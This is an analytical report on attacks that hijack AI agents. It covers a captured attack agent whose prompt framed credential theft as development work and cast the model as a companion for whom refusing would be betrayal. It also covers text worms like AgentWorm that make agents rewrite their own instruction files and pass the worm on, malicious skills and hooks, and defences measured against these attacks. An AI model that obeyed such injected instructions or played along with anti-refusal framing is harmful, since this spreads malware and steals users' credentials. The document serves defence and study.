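The instructions were for an agent that would search the internet for vulnerable systems, break into them, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency for the attackers. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the request defined about 74 tools. To keep the model from refusing, the attackers described reading API keys and .env files as ordinary development work and told the model to play a devoted companion for whom refusal would be a betrayal.

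A day later, the decoy received a request from a different address to decode a command. The command contained a script, apparently intended for servers that manage cameras, that would download a program for mining the cryptocurrency Monero. According to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026), the script would also hide the program and erase logs.

The decoy ran neither the agent's tools nor the script, so Symantec saw what the attackers wanted the agent to do but did not see it break into a system, steal a password or mine anything. The 100,000 steps are a limit in the instructions, and nobody observed a run of that length. Attributing both requests to the same people is an inference. Markovic describes the second address as "rotated", which suggests a single group changing addresses, and the agent's instructions called for mining software.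 But another attacker could have found the same decoy.

The decoy recorded more than 127,000 outside requests. Most were searches for open models, attempts to use stolen API keys and probes for configuration files, and they came from tens of thousands of addresses. The requests show that many people or automated programs look for exposed AI services, but they do not measure how many attacks this agent made or how many victims it had.

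It is also unclear whether the agent would be a worm. Its instructions covered infecting machines and managing a botnet, a group of hijacked computers controlled by one attacker. Neither Markovic nor Poireault describes the agent copying itself or its model to those machines. It may work more like a conventional attack that is run from one place and uses a stranger's model for planning.

Symantec's researchers found that none of the individual techniques were new. They were more concerned that combining these techniques in one agent would let less skilled attackers run a broad campaign. That concern is reasonable, but the captured instructions alone are not enough to confirm it. The owner of an exposed model could cut the agent off by requiring a login, but the agent could then look for another open server.

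## Which defences stop the theft and the spread

An attack on an agent has to get in, run, capture a credential, use it and reach another victim. Most defences block only one or two of these steps. Screening on ClawHub, for example, may catch a malicious skill before anyone installs it, but it has no effect on a hook that arrives in a colleague's repository.

### Stopping hooks before they run

The Shai-Hulud worms add hooks and editor tasks to the repositories they can reach, so the earliest chance to stop them is before anyone opens the project. Fogel advises developers to treat committed settings files for coding agents as untrusted code, and to read them before opening a cloned project in an AI tool. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) recommends that companies require approval for every change to these files, record a hash of each file (a short code that changes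 whenever the file does), and have the build server stop if the hash no longer matches.

Attackers can get around both checks. According to Unit 42, the attacker who infected Red Hat's npm packages in June 2026 bypassed code review. Approval rules often cover only a project's main branch, but Mini Shai-Hulud wrote to as many as 50 branches. A hash check on the build server does not protect a developer who has already opened the infected branch on her laptop.

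If nobody notices the hook, the next defence is the trust dialog. In VS Code, a folder the user has not trusted stays in Restricted Mode, which according to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* disables agents and blocks the terminal by default. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo Based Attacks* (2026) quotes a developer known as Tyriar, who argued that this is the protection users need. Tyriar thought that turning off automatic tasks by default would not help much, because a user who trusts a malicious folder is exposed in other ways too.

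Tyriar is right that an editor runs project code for many ordinary features, but an automatic task runs as soon as the folder opens, whereas a malicious build script runs only when someone builds the project. One click on the trust dialog also lets agents run the npm scripts listed in a project's package.json without asking. Microsoft's *December 2025 (version 1.108)* release notes explain that this is allowed because the user has already trusted the folder. Miasma put its command in that file as the project's test script, so an agent with this automatic approval could start the malware just by running the tests.

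Claude Code's trust dialog has also failed to block code from untrusted projects. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes flaws that let a project run code before the user had accepted the dialog. Anthropic fixed them in version 2.0.71. A later flaw, described in Rapid7's *CVE-2026-40068*, let an attacker who knew or guessed the path of a trusted folder make Claude Code treat a malicious repository as that folder, so the repository's hooks ran immediately. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.84.

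#### What the framework makers have changed

Microsoft changed VS Code's trust process in the summer of 2026. According to GitHub (2026), users can now browse a new folder safely and decide later whether to trust it. This lets them read the hooks before trusting the folder, but they have to know what to look for. VS Code also waits two hours before automatically installing a new version of an extension. This delay would avoid malware that researchers report within an hour or two, but some infected packages have stayed online for days.

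In the same releases, Microsoft turned on browser-control tools by default and changed the Autopilot mode so that agents can work longer without a person's help. The trust dialog is better, but agents can now do more once the user accepts it.

Companies can use a Claude Code setting called `allowManagedHooksOnly`. According to Anthropic, it blocks hooks from users, projects and plugins, except plugins that administrators have forced on. It also restricts some other settings, such as the status line, to values that administrators control. This is the most reliable of the hook defences because it works even if a developer trusts an infected project.

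A weaker defence is for individual users to turn off all hooks in their own settings. A project's settings file can turn the hooks back on, so a worm that edits this file could undo the user's choice. Turning hooks off with a launch option overrides the project's settings. Claude Code also has a menu that lists every hook and its source, but a developer who opens it in an infected project she already trusts will usually be too late, because the session-start hook will have run.

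Anthropic still lets hooks in a project's settings run without a trust dialog when a script starts Claude Code. But hooks that belong to a project's subagents (helper agents with their own instructions) run only if someone has accepted the dialog for that folder in an ordinary session. Extending this rule to all project hooks would protect many build servers, though it would also break automated jobs that depend on legitimate hooks.

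Fogel wants every tool to ask the user before it runs committed hooks for the first time. That would not catch a hook that is added later to a project the user has already trusted. A tool could catch it by asking again whenever a hook changes and showing the new command.

### Written rules and command limits

Hook controls do not stop a worm made of text, because the model reads the text as part of its normal work. Zhang and colleagues tested several defences against AgentWorm on four of their five models. Without any added defence, the worm succeeded in 65% of trials on these models.

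The simplest defence was to add safety rules to the agent's workspace files. The researchers took the rules from advice and templates that OpenClaw users had published. The mildest set gave general rules, such as asking before acting externally and never running commands from untrusted content. The next set added that web pages, emails and other people's messages are data, not instructions. The strictest set also told the agent never to change its own workspace files because of a message, a web page or a skill's setup instructions.

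| Rules in the workspace files | Link | Skill | Direct text | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 81% | 59% | 65% |
| General caution | 45% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Also treat outside text as data | 45% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| Also protect the workspace files | 25% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

Even under the strictest rules, which describe this attack almost exactly, the worm succeeded more than a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that the rules usually failed because the safety rule and the worm's instructions were both in AGENTS.md. The model gave them equal authority and followed the worm's numbered steps, which were more specific than the safety rule's general prohibition.

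The differences between the milder sets are less certain. Each percentage for a single route comes from 60 trials, so the rise from 65% to 75% for malicious skills is only six trials and could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the wording, but they would need more trials to show that.

OpenClaw can also limit which shell commands an agent runs. The researchers tried allowing only six commands that read files or display information, and then tried turning off the shell completely. Both settings blocked all three payloads.

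| Defence | Worm saved in AGENTS.md | Payload ran after restart | Worm passed on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Command limits | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Command limits blocked the payload, but the worm kept spreading at nearly the normal rate. The last column shows zero for this defence only because success required all three parts, including the payload. OpenClaw edits files with a separate tool that limits on the shell do not cover, so the agent could write the worm into AGENTS.md and recommend it to others without running any commands.

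Even the zero result for the payload may depend on how the researchers built it. They first describe the payload that fetches new instructions as using the agent's web tool, so that it would work with the shell turned off, but in the defence test they describe it as using a shell command. A version that used only the web tool might still have worked.

### Why the sandbox worked

In the sandbox test, OpenClaw ran the agent's tools inside a Docker container, a closed environment with its own files. The agent could still add the worm to AGENTS.md, but only to a copy in the container. The real file stayed clean, so the next session started without the worm. This defence did not depend on the model detecting an attack, so the result was the same for all four models.

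The researchers tested for spreading in a new channel after the infection attempt, so the zero result does not cover agents that pass on a message in the same conversation where they receive it. Microsoft's agents did this in the relay game, and Zha and Wang's agents did it when they could not write files. OpenClaw's sandbox does not prevent this, because the Gateway, which handles the chat channels, stays outside it.

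The result also depends on how much access the sandboxed agent has to its workspace. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* page, in a version from July 2026, describes three levels. By default, the agent gets a separate workspace. With read-only access, it can see the real files but its file-editing tools do not work. With read-write access, it works on the real files, which would let the worm change the real AGENTS.md again. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing read-write access.

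A container also limits theft, because malware inside it cannot read the keys and browser data in the rest of the user's account. By default, OpenClaw refuses to give the sandbox access to common credential folders. But plugins, including malicious ones, run outside the sandbox in the Gateway's process. The owner can also allow particular commands to run outside the sandbox. OpenClaw calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary".

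#### What a sandbox costs

OpenClaw's default container has no network access, so the agent cannot download a package or call an online service from a script. It also lacks Node.js, which many skills need. The container does not receive the host machine's environment variables, so a skill that needs an API key does not work until the owner supplies the key separately. The owner can fix each problem with some effort, but some fixes give malware a way out of the container.

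One compromise is to sandbox every session except the owner's main one. Group chats then run in a container, while the owner's requests keep full access to the machine. This is well suited to defending against AgentWorm, because the worm spreads through group chats. But if the agent reads a malicious web page in the main session, the attacker could still get access to the whole machine.

Coding agents are harder to contain because their work eventually has to leave the sandbox. Docker's *Workspace trust* page warns that a sandboxed agent normally edits the user's real project folder. The agent can add an editor task that runs on the user's machine when she later opens the project outside the sandbox. It can also add commands that run when she saves her work in Git, and these do not appear in Git's usual list of changes. Docker recommends reviewing the folder after each session as if an untrusted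 contributor had made the changes.

Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code displays a warning and runs the commands without it. Anthropic's sandbox documentation describes a setting that makes Claude Code refuse instead. A company that relies on the sandbox should turn this setting on, because a developer in a hurry may not read the warning.

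### How many people use these protections

On April 27, 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected 104 OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub, including 36 backups of users' settings and 14 files from active deployments. None of these 50 limited what the agent could do by turning on the sandbox or restricting shell commands. But 31 required a login for the Gateway to control who could talk to the agent, so most of the owners had thought about security.

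The 50 files are not a random sample. If they were, finding none with the sandbox turned on would suggest that at most about 7% of users had turned it on. But people who publish their configuration may be less careful than average, and companies with strict security are unlikely to put theirs on a public site. The files are also a tiny fraction of the 40,000 active instances.

The search may also have missed some sandboxes. Zhang and colleagues say they looked for a setting called `tools.sandbox`, but OpenClaw's July documentation gives `agents.defaults.sandbox` as the main switch. The setting may have been renamed after April. If it was not, some users could have had a working sandbox that the survey did not count. The low adoption is still believable because the sandbox is off by default and takes some work to set up.

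Reported problems with command approvals help explain why users leave protections off. One user spent 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and went back to an older version. Another permanently approved a harmless command and found that this had approved the whole shell, which defeated the purpose of requiring approval.

Zhang and colleagues want OpenClaw to turn on the sandbox by default. This would probably do more than further advice, because many users start from published templates and may never look at the sandbox settings. The researchers also examined 393 of these templates for SOUL.md, and more than half had no security rules.

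### Tracking untrusted text

A sandbox protects files by keeping the agent away from them, whereas Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, lets the agent use files but tracks which ones contain untrusted text. It targets the steps a text worm uses to spread: the agent writes untrusted text to a file, reads it later and then takes a high-risk action, such as messaging another agent.

The runtime, which is the part of the framework that carries out the model's requests, enforces different rules for different kinds of text.

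| Text | What the agent can do | What the runtime blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Files that set the agent's identity and rules | Read them | Any change by the agent; the owner has to update them separately |
| Ordinary files containing untrusted text | Write them, or check them with a program that returns only a short result | Loading them into the model's context while the agent can take high-risk actions |
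| Long-term memory | Suggest new memories | Loading a suggestion before it passes fixed checks on its format, source, scope, authority and age |
| Web pages, emails and other people's messages | Read, summarize and sort them | High-risk actions afterwards, unless someone approves them |

For an ordinary file $f$, let $R(f)$ be a read that puts the file's text into the model's context, and $W(f)$ a write that may add untrusted text. The permitted order is:

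$$R(f)^{*}\,W(f)^{*}$$

The star means "any number of times, including none". The agent can read the file any number of times and then write untrusted text to it any number of times, but it cannot read the file after the first such write. In practice, the runtime can still allow a later read if it first removes the agent's ability to do anything dangerous.

#### The idea of the proof

Zha and Wang prove that an attacker's text cannot complete the whole sequence if the runtime follows these rules. Their proof divides the ways the text can reach the model into two cases.

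If the text comes from a file where an agent saved it earlier, loading it would break the permitted order, so the runtime refuses and it never reaches the model. If the text comes directly from outside, such as in a message, there is no earlier write to detect. The runtime lets the model read it, but then marks the model's state as contaminated and blocks high-risk actions. Anything the model writes in that state gets the same mark, so saving the text under another name does not remove the mark.

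In the AgentWorm example, Bob would become contaminated after reading Alice's malicious message, and could then neither edit AGENTS.md nor forward the message. Bob might save the text in a notes file, but that file would be marked. In a new session, the runtime would not load the notes while Bob could post in the chat, so the text would not get from the file to Carol.

#### Whether the assumptions hold

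The proof requires the runtime to check every read that exposes the model to text. This is easy for the agent's own file-reading tool and much harder for a shell. If an agent runs a project's tests and a failing test prints a sentence from a marked file, that sentence enters the context window as program output. The runtime would have to trace the sentence to that file or treat all such output as untrusted. Zha and Wang acknowledge that a framework without central control over file access would need help from the operating system or a container.

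The marks also have to stay with a file's contents when a program copies the file, compresses it or sends it to another machine. Zha and Wang attach the mark to the file itself, not just its name, and treat downloaded files as untrusted from the start. That covers most copies that arrive from elsewhere, but if even one program on the same machine failed to preserve the mark, the text would look clean.

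Human approval is a more basic limit. In the proof, the runtime always denies a high-risk action after untrusted input, but the practical design also lets a person approve it. The guarantee then depends on that person's judgement, and most people in Li and colleagues' experiment did not notice when an agent was deceiving them. The proof also does not cover ordinary malware, such as an infostealer that a hook starts directly, because it can run without the model reading anything.

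#### How much work survives

Zha and Wang report that RTW-A blocked all their attacks without disrupting legitimate work. They tested it on one of their three frameworks and have postponed publishing how much it slows the agent down. They also do not report how many ordinary tasks they tried or how often a user had to approve something, so it is hard to know what they count as disruption.

If applied strictly, the rules would block a lot of ordinary work. In the AgentWorm example, Carol's greeting is a message from outside and a reply is a high-risk action, so Bob would need approval to return the greeting. A coding agent would have similar trouble because it has to read other people's code and then run tests in the shell, which is also a high-risk action. After each edit, the file might also carry a mark that stops the agent from reading its own work. Developers who had to approve every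 step would probably turn the system off, as OpenClaw users did with command approvals.

The rules suit other jobs better. An agent that sorts email or summarizes documents can read any amount of untrusted text, because it doesn't need to run commands afterwards. Developers can also divide a task between two sessions. One reads a web page and returns only a date or a price, and the other acts on that result without seeing the page. Claude Code already does something a little like this for most web pages, using a separate model call to read the page and pass on an answer. But the answer is ordinary text, so an attacker's instruction might survive in it, and it would still count as untrusted under RTW-A.

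### Limiting what a stolen credential can do

Any of these defences can fail, so it also matters what a thief could do with a stolen token. A short lifetime limits how long the thief can use it, and narrow permissions limit what the thief can reach. Narrow permissions usually matter more against a worm. Miasma and the August worm spread so fast that a token lasting only an hour would still have allowed much of the damage.

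Suppose a developer can edit ten repositories but gives her agent a token for only the one it is working on. A worm that steals this token can infect one repository instead of ten, even if the token lasts for months. Teams can also require confirmation before an agent uploads code or writes to another repository, as Fogel recommends.

Short token lifetimes help even less if malware runs where it can request new tokens. Hades ran on build servers, where it could request a new publishing token. To prevent this, a team has to keep untrusted code out of the release process.

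#### Secrets that the agent never sees

A secret broker is a program that uses a credential for the agent without revealing it. Claude Code's cloud sessions have one for GitHub. The agent runs in a virtual machine that holds only a temporary credential for that session. When the agent downloads or uploads code, the request goes to a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the user's real GitHub credential and forwards the request. The real credential never enters the virtual machine, so the model cannot repeat it in a chat and an infostealer there cannot find it.

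The broker prevents long-term theft better than immediate spread, because malware could still misuse it while the session is running. The malware might upload a malicious hook through the proxy, which would have no obvious way to distinguish that request from the agent's normal work. Anthropic's proxy blocks branch deletion, and GitHub still applies the project's rules about who can change what, but the session can bypass those rules if the user's account can.

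Claude Code has less protection on a user's own computer. On a Mac, it stores its keys in the keychain when it can. On Linux, it stores them in a file that other users cannot open, but malware running in the same account can. Similarly, when a skill in OpenClaw's sandbox needs an API key, the owner has to put the key in the container, where a malicious skill could read it.

#### The false password dialog

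Neither narrow tokens nor a broker protects a password that a user types into a fake dialog. In the AMOS attacks, the user gives the malware her computer's login password. Unlike a narrow token, this password does not expire when a task ends. A broker cannot hide it, because the user already knows it and enters it without going through the broker.

A broker can still help indirectly by keeping the most valuable credentials on another machine, so that a thief who opens the keychain with the stolen password will not find them there.

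The better protection is to keep the malware from displaying the dialog. A program sandboxed in a container or a cloud machine normally cannot open a window on the user's desktop. This works only if the whole installation happens inside the sandbox. If the agent tells the user to install a "driver" by hand, as GPT-4o did in TrendAI's test, the program runs on the user's own computer, where the sandbox cannot block the dialog.

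### What to do after an infection

People usually revoke a stolen token immediately. With Hades and some other Shai-Hulud variants, revoking it can trigger a program that deletes the victim's files.

*Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) describes a similar program in the August worm that infected keyv. The program is named "GitHub Token Validity Monitor", which sounds like a harmless developer tool. If GitHub rejects the stolen token, the program runs a command from the attacker. The attacker can change this command, so nobody can know in advance what it will do. The program removes itself after 24 hours.

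JFrog doubted that this program was active, but a victim can't easily tell, and a safe order of recovery costs little by comparison. Marinho recommends the following steps:

1. **Disconnect the machine from the network.** The program reacts to a rejection from GitHub, and without a connection it cannot receive one. Disconnecting also stops further uploads of stolen data.
2. **Save the evidence.** Leave the machine switched on, because its memory may contain useful information, and copy the malicious files without running them.
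3. **Remove the malware.** This includes the monitoring program, the hooks in Claude Code and VS Code, and any infected packages that remain in local storage.
4. **Revoke and replace the credentials.** The npm token comes first, to stop the worm from publishing more packages, followed by GitHub, cloud services and everything else on the machine.
5. **Look for misuse.** Check for unfamiliar repositories, package versions and activity in cloud accounts.

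Fogel gives much the same order for Hades. Tenable, however, advises developers to replace GitHub tokens immediately after installing an untrusted package, without waiting for proof of an infection. Tenable is right that disconnecting the victim's machine leaves the attacker's copy of the token working, so the worm can keep spreading while the victim cleans up.

Disconnecting the computer first resolves most of this conflict, because it takes about a minute and stops the monitoring program from checking the token. If removing the malware will take hours, this suggests that the victim could revoke the token from a clean machine in the meantime. This is riskier than Marinho's order, because the program might still react if someone reconnects the computer too early. Hades could also copy itself to other machines over SSH, so the victim would have to disconnect every machine that might be monitoring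 the same token.

The threat was still present in October. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that the worm in the Tensorlake package could delete the user's home folder on Linux or profile folder on Windows after a revocation. The article is not a very reliable source on this family of malware, and dates the first Shai-Hulud worm to August 2026, almost a year late. But it attributes its advice to Socket and StepSecurity, and the behaviour it describes closely matches that of Hades.

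Recent backups reduce the danger if they are stored where the malware cannot delete them. Marinho also recommends rebuilding any build server or other machine where the malware definitely ran. Removing the known files may not be enough, because the attacker could have run other commands that nobody has found.

Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes how the software company prepared for this in May. Its staff scanned all the company's computers centrally, without disturbing any malware that might be running, and planned to disconnect infected machines and copy their disks before replacing any credentials. The scan found no infected machines, so Infinum never had to test the rest of the plan.

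## How much agent frameworks add to security risk

That recovery plan would also suit a victim who had never used an AI agent, except for the search for agent hooks and altered workspace files. Researchers disagree about whether agents create a new kind of risk or mostly give familiar malware another way onto a machine.

### The case that agents create a new risk

In December 2025, David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained prompt injection, a problem with how language models read, by comparing it with an older attack. SQL is a language for database commands. If a website pastes a visitor's name straight into a command, a visitor can type part of a command instead of a name and make the database run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the name separately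 so that the database cannot run the name as a command.

A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. David C accepts, however, that a model tricked by an injected instruction does little harm if it cannot do anything dangerous. This is a stronger reply than pointing out that people also mistake a stranger's text for a legitimate instruction when they fall for phishing emails. The article recommends limiting the system's actions with ordinary code, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is intolerable.

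Agents can do dangerous things, though, because their users want them to. *Technical Report* (2026), a survey of malicious skills, describes personal agents' access to credentials, code and files as "unprecedented". Unit 42 argues that skills differ from npm and PyPI packages because nothing separates a skill's instructions from the agent's authority. A malicious skill can use accounts the agent is already signed in to.

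Any program a user runs, including an npm installation script, could already read most of the files an agent can read, so "unprecedented" is too strong a word for that access. The signed-in accounts are a better example of something new. Ordinary malware can also steal a session cookie, but its author has to write code for each service or sign in by hand. An agent is already connected and can write a plausible message to a colleague.

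CrowdStrike adds that agents make malware harder to notice. Attackers have long used programs that come with Windows, such as PowerShell, because activity from these programs looks normal, a practice known as "living off the land". CrowdStrike calls SANDWORM_MODE's version of this "living off the AI toolchain". But half of CrowdStrike's argument concerns build servers, which committed code and published packages automatically before coding agents existed. Agents have spread this kind of automated activity to developers' laptops.

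Agent frameworks also add risk by saving instructions that malware can change. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes real skills that change what an agent will do the next time it starts. Malware could already survive a restart without a model, for example through scheduled jobs or, in SANDWORM_MODE's case, changes to Git. An agent's saved instructions are harder to police, though, because they are supposed to change. A security tool can raise an alarm when a system file changes, but an alarm every time an agent updates its notes would be useless.

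VirusTotal also lists propagation, which it calls "semantic worms", among the techniques it has seen in skills, and it illustrates each technique with one skill. A skill that contains instructions to spread is evidence that somebody tried to get agents to spread it, but much weaker evidence that agents followed them.

An agent also connects accounts that used to be separate. OpenClaw works with more than 50 messaging platforms, according to Zhang and colleagues, so an infected agent could carry text from a public forum into a company's private chat. Apps on a phone do not read a message in one account and decide to act in another, even though the phone has just as many accounts. How much this adds to the risk depends on how often agents message each other, which nobody has measured.

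The argument that agent frameworks add security risk is stronger when AgentWorm's four requirements are considered together. It needs a model that accepts a stranger's instruction, permission to edit a file, a framework that reloads the file, and a channel with other agents in it. Each has a precedent in older software, but it is hard to name an older program in which a polite chat message could exploit all four.

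### The case that the risk is mostly old

Trend Micro, whose TrendAI team analysed the AMOS skills, says AMOS is "not a new malware family". Its operators first spread it through fake error pages that persuaded people to paste a command, then through pirated Mac software, then through answers planted in ChatGPT and Grok, and finally through skills. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users* found that the ClawHub campaign relied on persuasion and needed no technical exploit.

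The AMOS version in those skills did not collect .env files, where agent users often keep API keys. Trend Micro does not know why. An infostealer designed for people who run agents would presumably have taken those files, so the attackers probably changed only how they delivered the malware.

An old infostealer can still do damage if it arrives through a poorly monitored channel, as the copied Paperclip skills did. Sceptics can answer that skill registries are poorly monitored because they are new. PyPI once had the same problem, and skill registries may catch up. If they do, part of the added risk will prove temporary.

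Package scripts are the best example for sceptics who doubt that agent frameworks add much risk. Npm packages could run code with the user's permissions long before agents existed, and WorkOS calls the installation script in August's keyv attack "by now routine". Raj describes the rogue MCP server in SANDWORM_MODE as "one interesting addition" to features known from earlier attacks. According to SecurityWeek's *New ‘Sandworm_Mode’ Supply Chain Attack Hits NPM*, Shai-Hulud hit roughly 800 npm packages in September and November 2025, months before Mini Shai-Hulud began adding hooks for coding agents.

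Fogel accepts that the idea is old but thinks the trigger has changed. A package script runs when somebody installs a package, whereas a hook can run when somebody opens a colleague's project. That difference became more important once npm stopped running new packages' installation scripts by default.

Agents may also increase the existing risk of installing a malicious package, because they install many packages, often without a person choosing them. The security company Bloom Security took measurements at dozens of organizations and found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine, a number that can approach 350 on a developer's machine (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*).

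The same article puts direct installations on developer machines at two to three a day, or 60 to 90 a month. This matches the developer figure only if the rate is per agent, since Bloom found five or more agents on such machines. More importantly, Adebayo doesn't say how many packages people installed by hand before they had agents. If agents have simply taken over those installations, the exposure has not grown.

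Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, blames the year's package worms on stolen publishing credentials that are "long-lived and broad", and mentions agent configuration mainly as a way for the worms to persist. His remedies, which include narrower tokens, a second authentication factor, and a second person to approve changes, would be the same if agents didn't exist.

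This describes the package worms well, and no known agent-to-agent attack has caused comparable damage. But Trent argues from three attacks and does not count losses, so the claim that most losses depend on stolen tokens is still a judgement from individual cases. Trent's argument also does little to explain worms like AgentWorm, which spread through permissions the agent already has. Agents also make more tokens available to steal, since they keep extra copies in transcripts and settings.

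### What happens without the agent

To help separate the two cases, we can ask whether the attack would still work if the agent framework and its model were removed and the attacker, the user and all the other software stayed the same.

| Attack | Does it work without the agent? | What is lost | How it uses the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMOS skills | Yes, if a person runs the installer | An installation that needs no person to type the command | Model's judgement |
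| Copied Paperclip skills | Partly, through packages and the copied program | The instructions that sent agents to the malware | Model's judgement |
| SANDWORM_MODE | Yes, including all three ways of spreading | The rogue MCP server | Model's judgement, for that server only |
| Hades | Yes, through Python packages, build servers and SSH | The hooks and written rules for AI tools | Mostly configuration |
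| AgentWorm | No | Everything | Model's judgement |

AMOS passes the test easily, because its operators had already spread it without agents. In some of TrendAI's trials, the agent only relayed the request to install a fake driver, and a web page could have made the same request. The skills were still useful to the attackers, because a person who would never paste a strange command into a terminal might let an agent run it while setting up a tool.

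The Paperclip campaign is less clear-cut, because only one of the four ways Zenity Labs found to start its malware required a model to follow the skill's instructions. The infostealer also ran when someone used one of the Python packages or installed the copied version of Paperclip after July 30, and when that program handled certain routine requests, such as listing companies. The attacker added the code for those requests on July 6, five days before turning the skills malicious.

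Without agents, the attacker would have had working malware but could have distributed it only through two short-lived Python packages and a look-alike repository that few people had reason to visit. Zenity Labs cannot say how many of the displayed installs led to an infection, so it is unknown how much the skills added to the malware's spread.

SANDWORM_MODE would have worked almost as well without an agent framework, because its own code did the searching and spreading, and the rogue server that needed a model seems to have been unfinished.

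How much agent frameworks added to the risk from Hades depends on which attacks the name covers. The infected Python packages needed no agent, but some companies also use the name for other attacks. The security company Zscaler treats the June 5 attack on editor settings and the June 8 attack on PyPI as separate waves, and also applies the name to an attack in May.

Even some of the repository infections could happen without an agent. Two of the five files that could start the malware, the VS Code task and the npm test script, need no AI features. A developer who trusted the project could still infect her computer by opening it.

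AgentWorm is the only one of the five attacks that would be impossible without an agent, and it is also the only one that has had no victims outside a laboratory. This favours the sceptics, but the test only shows whether an attack is possible without an agent, not how often it would succeed. The answers in the table would be the same even if an agent turned one infection into ten.

#### Judgement and configuration

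The last column of the table matters for defence. When an attack depends on a model's judgement, its success rate varies with the model, the wording and the settings. If the attack uses the agent's configuration instead, the framework runs the same command whichever model is installed, because it starts the command before the model reads anything. Fogel makes the same distinction and concludes that the two problems need different controls.

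A framework's maker could block unapproved hooks tomorrow and lose only a convenience. No comparable switch exists for judgement.

The purest attacks on judgement found in the wild are the two ClawHub skills that made agents recommend the publisher's referral links and pool cryptocurrency for a token launch. Neither stole credentials. Unit 42 points out that older referral fraud altered links people were about to click, while the referral skill produced the recommendation itself. A biased website could offer the same advice, but the user would know whose website it was.

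### Whether better models reduce the risk

Some evidence suggests that this problem may shrink as models learn to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped the AMOS installation that GPT-4o went along with, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted a text worm that Anthropic's researchers had placed in its SOUL.md file. If most users had models like these, attacks on the model's judgement would fail far more often.

Greater ability does not automatically bring greater caution, however. AgentWorm did best against Minimax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of its failures there to mechanical errors in the models' output, with refusals playing a smaller part. A more competent model that was equally trusting would make fewer such errors and catch the worm more often. (The paper is not entirely consistent here, because it elsewhere credits safety filters with some of DeepSeek's resistance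 on the first attempt.)

The pessimistic view is that people respond to better models by giving them more access. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenClaw users commonly tell their agents to "default to action, not permission". A simple formula shows how this could cancel an improvement:

$$L = n \times p \times d$$

The expected damage per month is $L = npd$, where $n$ is the number of malicious instructions the agent reads in a month, $p$ is the chance that it follows one, and $d$ is the average damage when it does. If a new model lowered $p$ from 84% to 40%, the rates for the most and least compliant models in the AgentWorm tests, the expected damage would fall by about half. It would return to its old level if the agent read 2.1 times as many malicious instructions, or if newly connected accounts made each successful attack do 2.1 times as much damage.

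Small failure rates also add up. A model that follows one malicious instruction in 100 has about a 50% chance of following at least one in 69 attempts, if the attempts are independent. GLM-5's results suggest that real attempts are not fully independent, but attackers can look for a trick that works, so the average failure rate is a poor guide to safety.

Neither side has the data to settle this. Laboratories measure $p$ on invented attacks, and nobody has tracked whether the same users' $n$ and $d$ rise when they switch to a better model. The case for optimism is clearly weaker for hooks because the model can't refuse them, so any extra access the owner grants adds to the damage with no gain to offset it.

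Refusals can also help an attacker. Hades, for example, contained a comment that seemed designed to make cautious models refuse to inspect the file. Fogel therefore recommends treating a model's assessment of suspicious code as one signal among several, alongside conventional scanners that a written comment cannot influence.

### Design or defaults

Zhang and colleagues support both sides of this dispute. They attribute the weaknesses that AgentWorm exploits to the design of autonomous agents, and support this by adapting the worm to Hermes Agent. But they also blame the default settings, which disable the sandbox that stopped the worm in their tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites the same study as evidence that such a worm is "not literally unstoppable".

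The two positions are compatible. The design makes it possible for a chat message to become an instruction, and leaving the sandbox off by default lets that instruction reach the real AGENTS.md file. None of the public OpenClaw configurations from real users had the sandbox on, so the default determines what happens to most people in practice.

Hermes is mixed evidence for the design argument. Its extra protections made the worm less reliable but did not stop it. The researchers could not test infection through a link, because Hermes refuses to open addresses on the local machine or a private network, where test pages are usually hosted. A real attacker's page would be on the public internet, so this rule might not have blocked the attack. Hermes is also more exposed than OpenClaw in one respect, because it keeps one SOUL.md file for the whole machine, so a single malicious edit affects every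 session there.

According to David C, SQL injection dates from the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults and methods. That history supports the people who blame defaults for the security risk of agents. But developers could prevent SQL injection by making parameterised queries standard, and prompt injection has no equivalent fix. The best available default is to limit what the agent can do after it has read untrusted content.

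David C quotes a simple version of such a limit from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger cannot run commands on the user's laptop, so an agent reading the stranger's email should not be able to either. Like Zha and Wang's RTW-A, the rule does not depend on how good the model is. But it would block useful work, such as reading an invoice and then paying it.

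Zhang and colleagues propose dividing the context window into one zone for the owner's instructions and another for messages from outside. They acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate the labels. The division would probably lower the success rate of attacks, but it would not give the guarantee that a database gives, because the model would still read both zones.

Hooks are a simpler problem. The makers of agent frameworks chose to let a downloaded project run a command when someone opens it. Language models don't require this, so the makers can change the default, as Microsoft did with AutoRun.

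### What a measure of total risk would need

The overall added risk is the infection rate among people who use agents minus the rate among similar people who do not, but neither rate is available.

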